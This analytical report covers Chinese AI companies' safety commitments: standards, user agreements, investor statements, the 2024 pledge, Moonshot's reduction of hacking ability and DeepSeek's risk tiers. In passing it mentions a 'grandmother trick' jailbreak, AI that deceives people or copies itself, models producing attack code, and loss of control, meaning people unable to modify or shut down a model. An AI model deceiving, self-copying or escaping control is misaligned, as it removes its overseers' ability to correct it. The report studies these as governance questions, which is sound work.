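A company also cannot fail the assessment over the sentence on self-copying and weapons, because that sentence is in Chapter 4 and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. None of the 31 risks is about either subject, and companies do not have to include questions about them in the question bank. A company could complete every test, get three signatures and file without having considered them.

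Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime, iFlytek, Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax are among the more than 30 organisations that drafted the document. These companies had said almost nothing about safety when they launched their chatbots, but within about six months they had put their names to a warning about self-copying AI. The document is a poor guide to what any of these companies thought, because universities, government laboratories and a research institute of the police ministry also helped draft it.

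The warning disappeared when the authorities turned the document into a national standard. It was missing from the draft released for comment in May 2024, and Concordia AI found that it had not returned in the final version. Concordia AI gives no reason for the removal. The drafters may have thought that an instruction nobody could test did not belong in a technical standard, or that another document should deal with such risks. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek again helped draft the 2025 version, this time with DeepSeek and 360, but the text does not record who wanted the sentence removed.

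### Questions from outside

Outsiders do not have the companies' question banks, but they can question the chatbots. In 2025, China Media Project questioned Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek's R1-0528 as part of an argument about what the companies' later safety pledge means. It took its subjects from a set of sample questions that one of the main bodies behind the standard had helped to write. The set's makers marketed it as a supplement to the standard.

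The samples show the political risks much more clearly than the standard does. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, while Taiwan's democratisation and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as "undermining national unity". Academic research or public art can count as terrorism and extremism.

China Media Project asked the three models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and replied with set statements about how hard the Chinese government works to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes, but also promoted government initiatives and praised Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". Zhipu's model replied that there was "no such thing" when asked about democratisation in Taiwan.

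The standard may explain why none of these replies is a refusal in the usual sense. A chatbot breaks the 5% limit if it declines too many questions about ethnic groups or China's political system, but it may break the rules on national unity if it answers them freely. Reciting government policy meets both requirements. This explanation is an inference from the standard's wording, since China Media Project did not see how the companies trained their models.

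China Media Project got the DeepSeek answer through OpenRouter, an outside service that gives access to many companies' models, rather than through DeepSeek's own app. The official line therefore probably came from the model's training rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website. A developer who downloads such a model abroad, where the Measures do not apply, may get the political training along with it.

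China Media Project reports only one question put to three models and a second answer from one of them, with no repeated trials and no foreign model for comparison. It chose subjects where it expected problems. The answers show that approved models can behave this way, but not how often, and different wording or a question in Chinese might have produced different answers. They also date from two years after the first launches, so they are not evidence of how Ernie Bot or SenseChat answered in September 2023.

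The answers show that at least two companies trained or adjusted a model until it gave the official view on a subject in the sample questions. Their launch announcements did not mention this. The answers do not show that the engineers at Zhipu or DeepSeek regard Uyghur exchange programmes as dangerous, or consider political content a more serious problem than loss of control. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to pass these tests whatever its staff believe. Zhipu is the clearest case, since its chief executive signed the statement on red lines for AI in March 2024, and in 2025 its model denied that Taiwan had democratised.

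## User agreements and statements to investors

Article 9 of the Measures makes a chatbot company responsible for generated content and requires it to sign an agreement with registered users that sets out both sides' rights and duties. The agreement is a contract, unlike a speech or an ethics report, and companies use it largely to pass duties and risks on to users.

### What users take on

Alibaba's *通义用户服务协议* (2025) is the fullest example. It is the user agreement for Tongyi, the chatbot Alibaba originally launched as Tongyi Qianwen. This version took effect on 28 March 2025, so it is better evidence of Alibaba's general approach than of the exact wording users accepted in September 2023.

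| Duty in the Measures | Alibaba's terms for users |
|---|---|
| Keep out prohibited content (Arts. 4, 14) | Users must not produce or spread 29 listed kinds of content |
| Take effective measures on accuracy (Art. 4) | Alibaba cannot guarantee accuracy; users should check important information |
| Delete illegal content and report it (Art. 14) | Alibaba may delete content, close accounts and report users to the authorities |
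| Keep minors from becoming addicted (Art. 10) | The service is mainly for adults; minors need a guardian's consent and should avoid addiction |
| Label generated images and video (Art. 12) | Users must label synthetic audio and video that they publish |
| Run a complaints channel (Art. 15) | Users can complain in the app or by email |

Alibaba's clause on content lists the Measures among several laws that users must obey. The 29 banned kinds of content include material that subverts state power, harms the nation's honour or distorts the deeds of heroes and martyrs. They also include sensational headlines, celebrity scandals and inappropriate comments on disasters. Those bans make more sense for a social network than for a chatbot, and Alibaba probably took them from older rules on online content.

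The terms for Alibaba's legal assistant, *通义法睿服务协议* (2024), forbid users from inducing the model to generate certain content, including any information "involving national security and defence interests". Read literally, this ban could apply to a lawyer who asks about the law on state secrets.

Baidu also had a detailed list of banned uses. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 policies from nine AI developers around the world, including Baidu's user agreement for Ernie. The paper leaves out Alibaba's policy as too general, which seems inconsistent with the 29 items in the Tongyi agreement. The researchers may have used a different Alibaba text, or Alibaba may have added the detail later. The paper also describes Chinese regulators' pressure on companies to avoid topics such as "undermining national unity" as censorship.

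A company that threatens to suspend users is also fulfilling its own legal duty. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies, while the Measures go further and require providers to act against illegal use. Most of Alibaba's terms therefore belong at level 2.

One clause reaches level 3. In it, Alibaba tells users not to rely on the chatbot's answers about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, jobs, housing or medical care. The Measures do not require this precaution, but Alibaba leaves users to follow it themselves. Alibaba's later usage policy for Qwen, in force from December 2025, allows such uses if a human reviews the output. The policy also bans intimate images made without consent and content that encourages self-harm.

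Another clause makes outside safety research harder by requiring users to get written permission before they test Tongyi for weaknesses or try to get around its security functions. A researcher who tried the grandmother trick that Zhou Hongyi described could be breaking the contract, even if they meant to report the weakness.

iFlytek passes duties on to other businesses. *讯飞星火认知大模型隐私政策*, the privacy policy for its Spark model, requires developers who build on Spark to tell their own users that iFlytek will receive personal information, and to obtain their consent. For children under 14, the developer needs a parent's consent. iFlytek adds that it does not know or control how developers use the model and is not responsible for what they do with it. The Measures leave this division of duties open, and here the larger company settled it in its own favour.

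### Disclaiming accuracy while answering for content

Alibaba tells Tongyi users that it has done its best but, because of the limits of current technology, cannot yet guarantee that the output is true, accurate or reliable. Under the April draft of the rules, this disclaimer would have come close to admitting a breach, but Alibaba can make it and still comply with the final text.

A second disclaimer is harder to reconcile with Article 9. Alibaba says it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, truth, *anquan* or propriety of the content users encounter, much of which is AI-generated. It adds that it accepts responsibility where the law expressly requires it. This exception preserves Alibaba's duty under Article 9, which a contract with customers could not cancel anyway. But a user who reads only the disclaimer would be misled about who is responsible for the chatbot.

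Article 14 of the 2023 rules requires Alibaba to remove illegal content. Its user agreement gives the company the right to do so but no obligation, and doesn't promise that it will find such content in time. Alibaba owes the duty to the state, and the agreement is written so that users cannot enforce it.

Alibaba describes its safeguards more confidently in *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, its public notice about the filing of Qwen's algorithm and model. One filter checks the user's input before the model processes it, and the user gets a standard safe reply if the input fails. Another filter checks the output before the user receives it. *Anquan* in this notice means passing a filter, but in the Tongyi agreement it is among the qualities of content for which Alibaba disclaims responsibility.

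Other Chinese services have similar terms. Alibaba says in the rules for its Quark writing assistant (*夸克创作助手用户使用规则*) that the output is for reference only and cannot replace advice from doctors, lawyers or financial professionals. Users bear the risk unless the law provides otherwise. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic chatbots, reports that the terms of the companion app Maoxiang also describe its output as "for reference only" and make users bear the consequences of relying on it.

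Companies outside China use these disclaimers too. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. None of the six companies promised accuracy, and all made users responsible for keeping the output within the company's rules.

The practice also predates the Measures. *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) examined the terms of 13 services as of March 2023, including Baidu's ERNIE. Every provider made the user liable if the output infringed copyright, and the paper found no real differences by country. It concluded that AI companies were trying to present themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social media platforms had done. Article 9 rejects that position, but Alibaba's later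 terms still tried to keep some of the advantages of being an intermediary.

The Tongyi user agreement allows Alibaba to recover its losses from a user whose conduct leads someone else to bring a claim that the company has to pay. Suppose a user asks about a neighbour, the chatbot invents a criminal record, and the user posts it online. The neighbour can hold Alibaba responsible under Article 9 of the 2023 rules, but Alibaba could then try to recover the money from the user.

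It is uncertain whether a court would allow this. Edwards and colleagues think such clauses may be wholly or partly invalid in consumer contracts in many countries. The Chinese law article *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* argues that a provider that failed in its duty to review content should normally be able to recover from the user. But it would bar recovery when the harmful output came from unlawful sources or input and the user then spread it, because the provider should have checked both the sources and the input.

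In *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, 刘承韪 and 马瑞聪 (2025) make a reasonable case for giving users some duties. They argue that users should usually label generated content and check the results, since they choose the prompts and decide what to do with the answers. Users can check a name or a date before posting it, but most lack the knowledge to check whether a medical answer is right, and a mistake on that kind of question could hurt them most.

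### Baidu's statements to investors

In its annual report, a listed company warns investors about what could reduce its profits or the value of its shares. Harm to the public normally appears there only as a possible cause of fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Baidu's *Form 20-F* for 2023, filed with the American securities regulator, lists its ability to "obtain regulatory approvals from government authorities" as one of the things its forecasts could be wrong about. In a passage on its corporate structure, Baidu also warns that regulators would have "broad discretion" to act if it or its Chinese affiliates failed to keep a required permit.

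Neither passage is specifically about Ernie Bot, so they reveal little about how Baidu judged the dangers of generative AI. The passages, written for investors, describe permission as something a company might fail to get or might lose, whereas SenseTime and iFlytek's launch announcements had advertised it to customers as an achievement.

In January 2024, media reports cited an academic paper to link Ernie Bot to Chinese military research. Baidu responded on 15 January with a voluntary announcement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *Response to Media Reports* (2024), which Robin Li signed on behalf of the board.

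In its announcement, Baidu said that scholars at a Chinese university had written prompts and received answers using functions open to any user. It said it had not worked with them or their institutions on any business project, or provided them with a tailored service. It also said that the South China Morning Post, which first reported on their paper, had corrected its article. Baidu promised to run its AI products "in compliance with applicable laws and regulations and best corporate practices".

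The word "military" does not appear in the text. Baidu's answer to the suggestion of a partnership is clear and specific. Its defence also highlights the separate problem of military use of a public chatbot, because if the researchers used only ordinary functions, other military researchers could do the same. Baidu did not say whether its terms allowed such use or whether it would try to detect it.

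The closing promise is level 2. "Best corporate practices" might mean something beyond the law, but Baidu doesn't identify any. It also doesn't say which laws apply to a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands that operates mainly in China and has shares traded in New York and Hong Kong.

Baidu (2024) also issued the statement as an English press release with its standard warning to investors. The warning lists competition, intellectual property lawsuits and Chinese internet policy among the factors that could affect results, but does not mention harm caused by AI. Li had spoken about losing control of advanced AI less than eight months earlier, but Baidu was unlikely to repeat that in a short reply to a damaging news story.

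### The essay on iFlytek's learning device

In October 2023 a parent complained about an essay on an iFlytek study tablet for children. The essay was about Lin Xiangru, an ancient Chinese statesman. According to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*, the parent said the device had described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. Reuters could not verify the account, but iFlytek acknowledged a problem with the content and removed the essay.

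On 24 October the shares closed at 46.70 yuan, down 9.97%, as 財華香港網 (2023) reported. This was practically the largest fall that the exchange allowed in a day. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0* puts the loss of market value at over 10 billion yuan. Tongzhou Old Cat (2023), in *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day*, gives the higher figure in the title, and it checks out. The article's details of the chairman's holding imply about 2.31 billion shares, and each lost about 5.17 yuan:

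2.31 billion × 5.17 yuan ≈ 11.9 billion yuan

iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said that a supplier had provided the essay for a trial. The company punished the supplier and some of its own staff, and began a systematic check of its material. It also extended the content review system for its large model to the learning device. Tongzhou Old Cat reports that customer service had told the parent that the essay had already been reviewed. Feng, in *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*, notes that many parents were still dissatisfied and wanted more effective solutions.

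If Liu's account is right, the essay was supplied material, not something a chatbot wrote for the child, and the failure was in ordinary editorial checking. In that case, Reuters was wrong to present the episode as an example of how unpredictable generative AI can be. Liu offered the review system built for generative AI as the remedy, which suggests that iFlytek had been checking its chatbot more strictly than its children's reading material.

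The essay may not explain the whole fall. iFlytek had reported on 19 October that its third-quarter profit was down 82%, and 財華香港網 connects the weak share price with those results. But investors had already had time to react to them. *IFlytek’s Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks* (Shi, 2023) reports that the shares fell 5.1% to 51.08 yuan on 20 October. Judging by the size of the fall on the 24th, they had recovered slightly to about 51.87 yuan by the close on the 23rd, before the story spread.

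iFlytek also released Spark 3.0 on the 24th, and some investors may have been disappointed or sold on the news. The shares had dropped 8.63% on 16 August, the day after the release of Spark 2.0, with no comparable scandal over content. The essay was probably the main trigger in October, but nobody can say how many of the 12 billion yuan it cost.

Even a small fraction of that sum would far exceed the April draft's maximum fine of 100,000 yuan. A paper loss for shareholders is different from a fine, and the share price can recover. Still, the possibility of such a loss gave companies a financial reason, in addition to the filing process, to put political content first. For iFlytek, parents' trust also mattered because its education business brought in 6.16 billion yuan in 2022.

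Non-political content could also move iFlytek's share price. In May 2023 the shares had fallen 4.26% in a day after people shared a screenshot of an article, apparently written by a chatbot, that accused the company of violating users' privacy. Caixin's *Iflytek Stock Plunges After Chatbot Cries Foul* (2023) called the claims unsubstantiated and noted that the tool's logo closely resembled Ernie Bot's.

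iFlytek was the victim this time, and it answered in legal terms. Its representative, quoted by the South China Morning Post, said that using language models to generate falsehoods was illegal, and threatened to sue anyone who fabricated information about the company. iFlytek treated the false article as the fault of whoever had produced it with the chatbot, and made no comment on which company's chatbot that was. Three months later, Article 9 made the chatbot's provider answerable as well.

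## Voluntary pledges and later model launches

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a voluntary pledge on AI safety. They included most of the companies that had opened chatbots to the public in 2023: Baidu, Alibaba, SenseTime, iFlytek, 360, Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent and a subsidiary of ByteDance. DeepSeek, Huawei and the startup 01.AI also signed. Baichuan and Kingsoft, which had opened chatbots in 2023, did not. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists all the signatories at the end. The alliance had drafted the 2019 pledge on human takeover of AI systems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat.

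The Measures had been in force for sixteen months by then, so the signatories knew what the law already required.

### What the companies promised

The pledge has six commitments. The table compares each with the nearest duty in the Measures.

| Commitment | What the companies promise | Nearest duty in the Measures | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Organisation | A safety team with a named leader, risk baselines, precautions for open-source releases | None | 3 |
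| II. Testing | Red-team tests before a model's release or update | Security assessment (Art. 17) | 3 |
| III. Data | Detecting poisoned data, encrypting and restricting access to business and user data | Data quality and personal information (Arts. 7, 11) | 2 or 3 |
| IV. Infrastructure | Regular simulated attacks on their own systems, a plan for incidents | A safe and stable service (Art. 13) | 3 |
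| V. Transparency | Disclosing safety measures and a model's limits and risks | Transparency (Art. 4) | 2 or 3 |
| VI. Research | Assessing bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots | Discrimination only (Art. 4) | 4, barely |

The promise about open-source releases fills a gap, since the Measures do not cover downloaded copies of a model. The testing promise adds less, because companies already had to test their models before filing.

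Commitment VI reaches level 4 because its list, which starts with bias, also mentions uncontrollable elements in agents (software that carries out tasks by itself). The companies promise to assess these elements, but not to prevent them or to hold back a product that has them.

None of the six commitments mentions the core socialist values. Companies face no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each chooses its own "realistic" risk baselines. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT did follow up, asking the signatories to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their risk evaluation methods, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as references.

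CAICT and several partners presented a revised version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Secrss (2025) reprinted it in Chinese and English. The revision adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, see this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The revision also drops the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents, which shifts its emphasis from loss of control toward misuse.

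The English text usually has "security and safety" where the Chinese has the single word *anquan*, so a foreign reader sees two subjects.

The revised text lists no signatories, so it is unclear who supports it. Zhang and colleagues report that five companies outside the original seventeen signed it, while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent.

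### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge from earlier in 2024, are stricter. The British and South Korean governments announced them in May at a summit in Seoul, where Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, and twenty companies have now signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. The Measures have no such provision, so the text is clearly level 4. The Chinese pledge doesn't commit anyone to withhold a model either.

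Zhang and colleagues found in June 2026 that none of the three Chinese companies that signed had published a framework, and as far as is known none had by early December. Five of the other seventeen signatories had not published one either, so the problem is not specifically Chinese. Companies can also change a framework after publishing it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

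Chinese AI companies have a domestic safety framework to copy, so the lack of one is not a good excuse. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, one of the organisations whose models the regulator approved in August 2023, published a framework with Concordia AI. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that more protection and oversight are needed, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risks in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. But the laboratory is a non-profit and has less to lose commercially from a rule that might stop a release.

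Zhipu may have become more cautious in practice. A September 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covers Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. Staging a release is a precaution, but outsiders can't tell from it what would make Zhipu halt one.

### Convergence, or political security first?

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, sees the December pledge as part of "a surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. Singer notes that the pledge and the Seoul text both cover red-teaming, transparency and safety teams, sometimes in identical words, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the pledge. Singer argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the international one. For example, it announced its own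 Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the declaration of the British safety summit in 2023.

The industry alliance's working groups produced recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 pledge also became the basis of binding rules, companies that repeated it would then be restating a legal duty.

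Singer is probably right about where the wording came from, and CAICT's references to OpenAI and Anthropic support this. The claim that both pledges commit companies to red-teaming "to identify severe threats" is much weaker. Under the Chinese text, companies should give priority to a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could do that by checking that a medical chatbot gives the right dose, without checking whether it could help someone make a weapon. Singer acknowledges that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and the Chinese ones do not, and suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive while it was trying to boost the economy. But the red lines are the part of the Seoul text that deals with severe risk, so the two pledges agree mostly on how a company should organise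 its safety work.

In a 2025 reply to Singer, Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that the words in the pledge get their meaning from China's content standards, which put violations of the core socialist values first. Drafts of those standards had circulated since February 2024, so the signatories knew what officials meant by a safety test. By Colville's count, ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the standards.

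The count is plausible. CSET's translation names at least eight of them, if subsidiaries count: Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek, DeepSeek, 360, China Mobile, 01.AI and MiniMax. But this proves less than Colville suggests, because some of the same companies also helped draft the 2024 version, which warned of AI that deceives people or copies itself. If helping to write a standard shows what a company means by *anquan*, then in February 2024 those companies took the word to include self-copying AI as well as separatism.

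CAICT, the body behind the pledge, has also tested models for dangers that have little to do with political content. In July 2025 it published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that one model was rated controllable risk, three low risk and nine medium risk, and Zhang and colleagues report that two were high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code out of the models. CAICT anonymised most of the results, so customers could not tell which company's models had done badly.

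This suggests that the pledge's organisers don't see safety only as political security, but it doesn't show that they share Singer's worries. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT later acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Colville has the stronger case on what companies must do. A company can be forced off the market for breaking the rules on political content, but it faces no formal penalty for ignoring the pledge. The *Digital Rights Report* (2026) from HRIC, a group that campaigns for human rights in China, cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that China's early AI rules were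 about controlling information, but that regulators have since used the same tools for labelling, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents. The political requirements have remained alongside the newer ones.

### How much companies publish at launch

The pledge also promised more openness, but there has been little so far. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

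Seven of the nine developers had signed the 2024 pledge, either directly or through a subsidiary. But the count is a poor measure of whether they kept it, because it covers several years before any pledge existed. The signatories promised to disclose their safety measures and inform the public of potential risks, which a company could arguably do without publishing a test score. Companies may also have run tests without publishing the results, and those that filed a public chatbot were required to run them.

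The count includes both Baidu and Alibaba, but the summary gives no separate figure for either and ends too early to include Alibaba's latest flagship, Qwen4-Max. Overall, safety results at launch are the exception in 2026, as they were in 2023, but the overall numbers don't show what level either company reached with its newest model.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

Moonshot, a Beijing startup that was not among the seventeen signatories, made one of those exceptions. It introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and promised to release its weights, the files that let anyone run the model on their own computers. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes most of the launch post as a list of benchmark gains, much like the announcements of 2023. But one section of the post explains how Moonshot measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, code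 that takes advantage of security flaws.

Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data, as Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 / 57.5 ≈ 17%

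The post belongs at level 4 because it discusses AI-assisted hacking, a risk the final Measures do not mention. It also describes a level 3 safeguard against that risk, whereas Robin Li's 2023 warning included no safeguard. The method suits a downloadable model because a filter on Moonshot's servers would not protect anyone once the weights were public. However, someone with the right data could still train the missing skills back into the model.

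Moonshot published its numbers even though they make the safeguard look modest. The third figure shows that the model it released was much better at hacking than the previous one. With only the first two, readers would have seen a company making its model less dangerous.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing a model

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy on "systemic risk". 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) lists the four risks the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model.

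For each risk, its testers have to establish what the model is able to do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They distinguish, for example, between a model that can deceive people and one that also tends to. They must also test models without the filters used on DeepSeek's own website, because those filters do not come with the downloaded weights.

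DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026; 程, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, 2026).

| Tier | Compared with other companies' models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards that preferably survive release, approval by an ethics committee |
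| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a recorded safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. This is close to the central promise of the Seoul commitments, although DeepSeek never signed them. It also gives specific meaning to the vague promises about risk baselines and open-source releases in the 2024 pledge that DeepSeek signed.

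One weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a DeepSeek model is in L2 because it is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model. If a rival then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model moves down to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, although it is exactly as capable as before. Several companies could raise one another's limits in this way.

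There is a reasonable argument for judging a model's risk against that of models already available. A criminal who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker one would protect hardly anyone. DeepSeek also requires its assessors to record how much a release adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to cumulative risk. The cumulative assessment could catch a slow build-up if assessors take it seriously.

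The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's teams, though it may invite outside experts. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek did commission an independent evaluation of its V4-Pro model from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. Five months earlier, DeepSeek was one of three companies to receive a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

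DeepSeek's policy is the clearest level 4 text from a Chinese AI company discussed so far, but official influence may have shaped it. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the CAC's guidance. Its principles include preventing loss of control, and its preface warns of more automated cyberattacks and raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could move beyond human control. Moonshot's launch post followed about a month later, and DeepSeek's policy within three months. Both companies went beyond the Measures on subjects that officials had just raised.

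Foreign law may also have influenced DeepSeek's policy. Its four risks are almost the same as those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term. Companies can use that code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. None of the four Chinese news reports on the policy mentions Europe, so the connection is an inference. If it is right, DeepSeek may have gone far beyond Chinese law partly to comply with EU law.

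## Studies of why Chinese companies repeat official language

Researchers have counted official phrases in tens of thousands of Chinese company documents, most of them from before 2022 and on subjects other than AI. Their findings on who uses such language, and when, help explain why companies are on record saying little at their 2023 launches except that they had approval.

### Official phrases in company reports

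In August 2021 Xi Jinping revived "common prosperity", an old Communist Party slogan, for a campaign to narrow China's wealth gap. Bloomberg News' *Chinese Firms Rush to Embrace Xi's 'Common Prosperity' Slogan* (2021) surveyed more than 4,000 stock exchange filings from the last two weeks of that month. At least 73 companies used the slogan, including some of China's most influential, but it appeared in less than 2% of the filings. Meituan, a food delivery company then under antitrust investigation, promised to promote common prosperity, and its founder pointed out that the company's name means "better together". A bottle maker said the slogan would help its market grow, but did not explain how.

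Yue, Zheng and Mao, in *Firms' Rhetorical Nationalism*, measured nationalist language over a longer period. They studied the section in which managers discuss the business in 41,285 annual reports for 2000 to 2020. They trained a word-embedding model, which places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and used it to list the words most closely related to four themes: national pride, hostility to foreigners, national revival and the company's part in that revival. A report's score is the weighted share of these words in its text.

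Nationalist language nearly doubled over the period. Companies that sold to consumers or had many individual investors used more of it, but Yue and colleagues found no evidence that companies dependent on subsidies did. They conclude that companies were appealing to the public more than to the government, though they found only correlations. Investors sometimes reward such language. For example, shares in the sportswear maker Li-Ning rose 10.74% when dozens of clothing companies publicly supported cotton from Xinjiang in March 2021.

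Mueller, Wen and Wu (2025), in *Public Displays of Alignment*, find that Chinese companies use more party-aligned language after regulatory inspections, and that the share prices of aligned companies fall further when something damages the party's reputation. They interpret the language as part of a bargain in which the company commits itself to the party's interests and the party refrains from seizing the company's wealth.

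The two papers also differ on profits. Yue and colleagues find more nationalist language at more profitable companies, while Mueller and colleagues find more aligned language at less profitable ones. Both findings can be right, because a company can use nationalist language without pledging loyalty to the party.

The result on inspections is the most relevant to chatbots because the companies that launched them in August 2023 had just been through a security assessment. Mueller and colleagues find aligned language more common in strategic sectors, which presumably include AI. If these companies behaved like others after an inspection, they should have used more party language that autumn. Coverage of the launches contains no party language from the companies, although they may have used it in other texts.

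### Biaotai and symbolic compliance

*Biaotai* (表态) means publicly declaring one's position. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes it as a call and response in which a leader introduces a fixed phrase and officials show support by repeating it word for word. The exact wording matters because party leaders hold that changing a phrase changes the judgement behind it. An official who says nothing may be quietly resisting.

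Wang writes about party officials, but regulators have demanded something similar from companies. In April 2021, days after fining Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan, the market regulator summoned 34 internet companies to a meeting held with the CAC and the tax authority. It ordered them to correct their behaviour and issue pledges to operate legally, according to Caixin's *Meituan, ByteDance Pledge to Comply With China's Antitrust Laws* (2021). Caixin's *China's Market Regulator Publishes Tech Firms' Vows of Virtue* (2021) reported that all 34 issued pledges within the week. ByteDance made 13 promises, and The Star's *JD.com, Meituan and ByteDance among the first to pledge antitrust compliance* (2021) found that the statements closely followed what officials had said at the meeting.

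Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 34 companies, so they knew how to write this kind of text when a regulator wanted it. Two years later, their chatbot announcements instead used "completed filing", which describes a product's legal status and is not a leader's phrase. Robin Li came much closer to biaotai in May 2023, when he borrowed Xi's "community of common destiny" for his proposal on international AI rules.

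Repeating a phrase takes little effort, and party leaders complain about officials who do nothing else. Scholars use the term "symbolic compliance" for an organisation changing its words but not its practice. Lin and Milhaupt (2021) found a way to measure this in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*. From 2015 the party required state-owned companies, but not private ones, to write the party's role into their charters, and the government published ten model clauses. Lin and Milhaupt searched the documents of 3,446 listed companies for 2015 to 2018, found 1,046 that had added clauses, and coded each charter by hand.

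About 10% of the state-owned companies had not complied, while almost 6% of the private ones had added clauses voluntarily. The table lists six of the ten clauses and the share of adopting companies that chose each one.

| Clause in the charter | State-owned adopters (%) | Private adopters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the party's constitution | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Set up a party committee | 99.7 | 98.6 |
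| Pay for party activities | 90.3 | 80.0 |
| Board consults the party committee first | 74.4 | 36.6 |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9 | 22.8 |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 34.3 | 4.8 |

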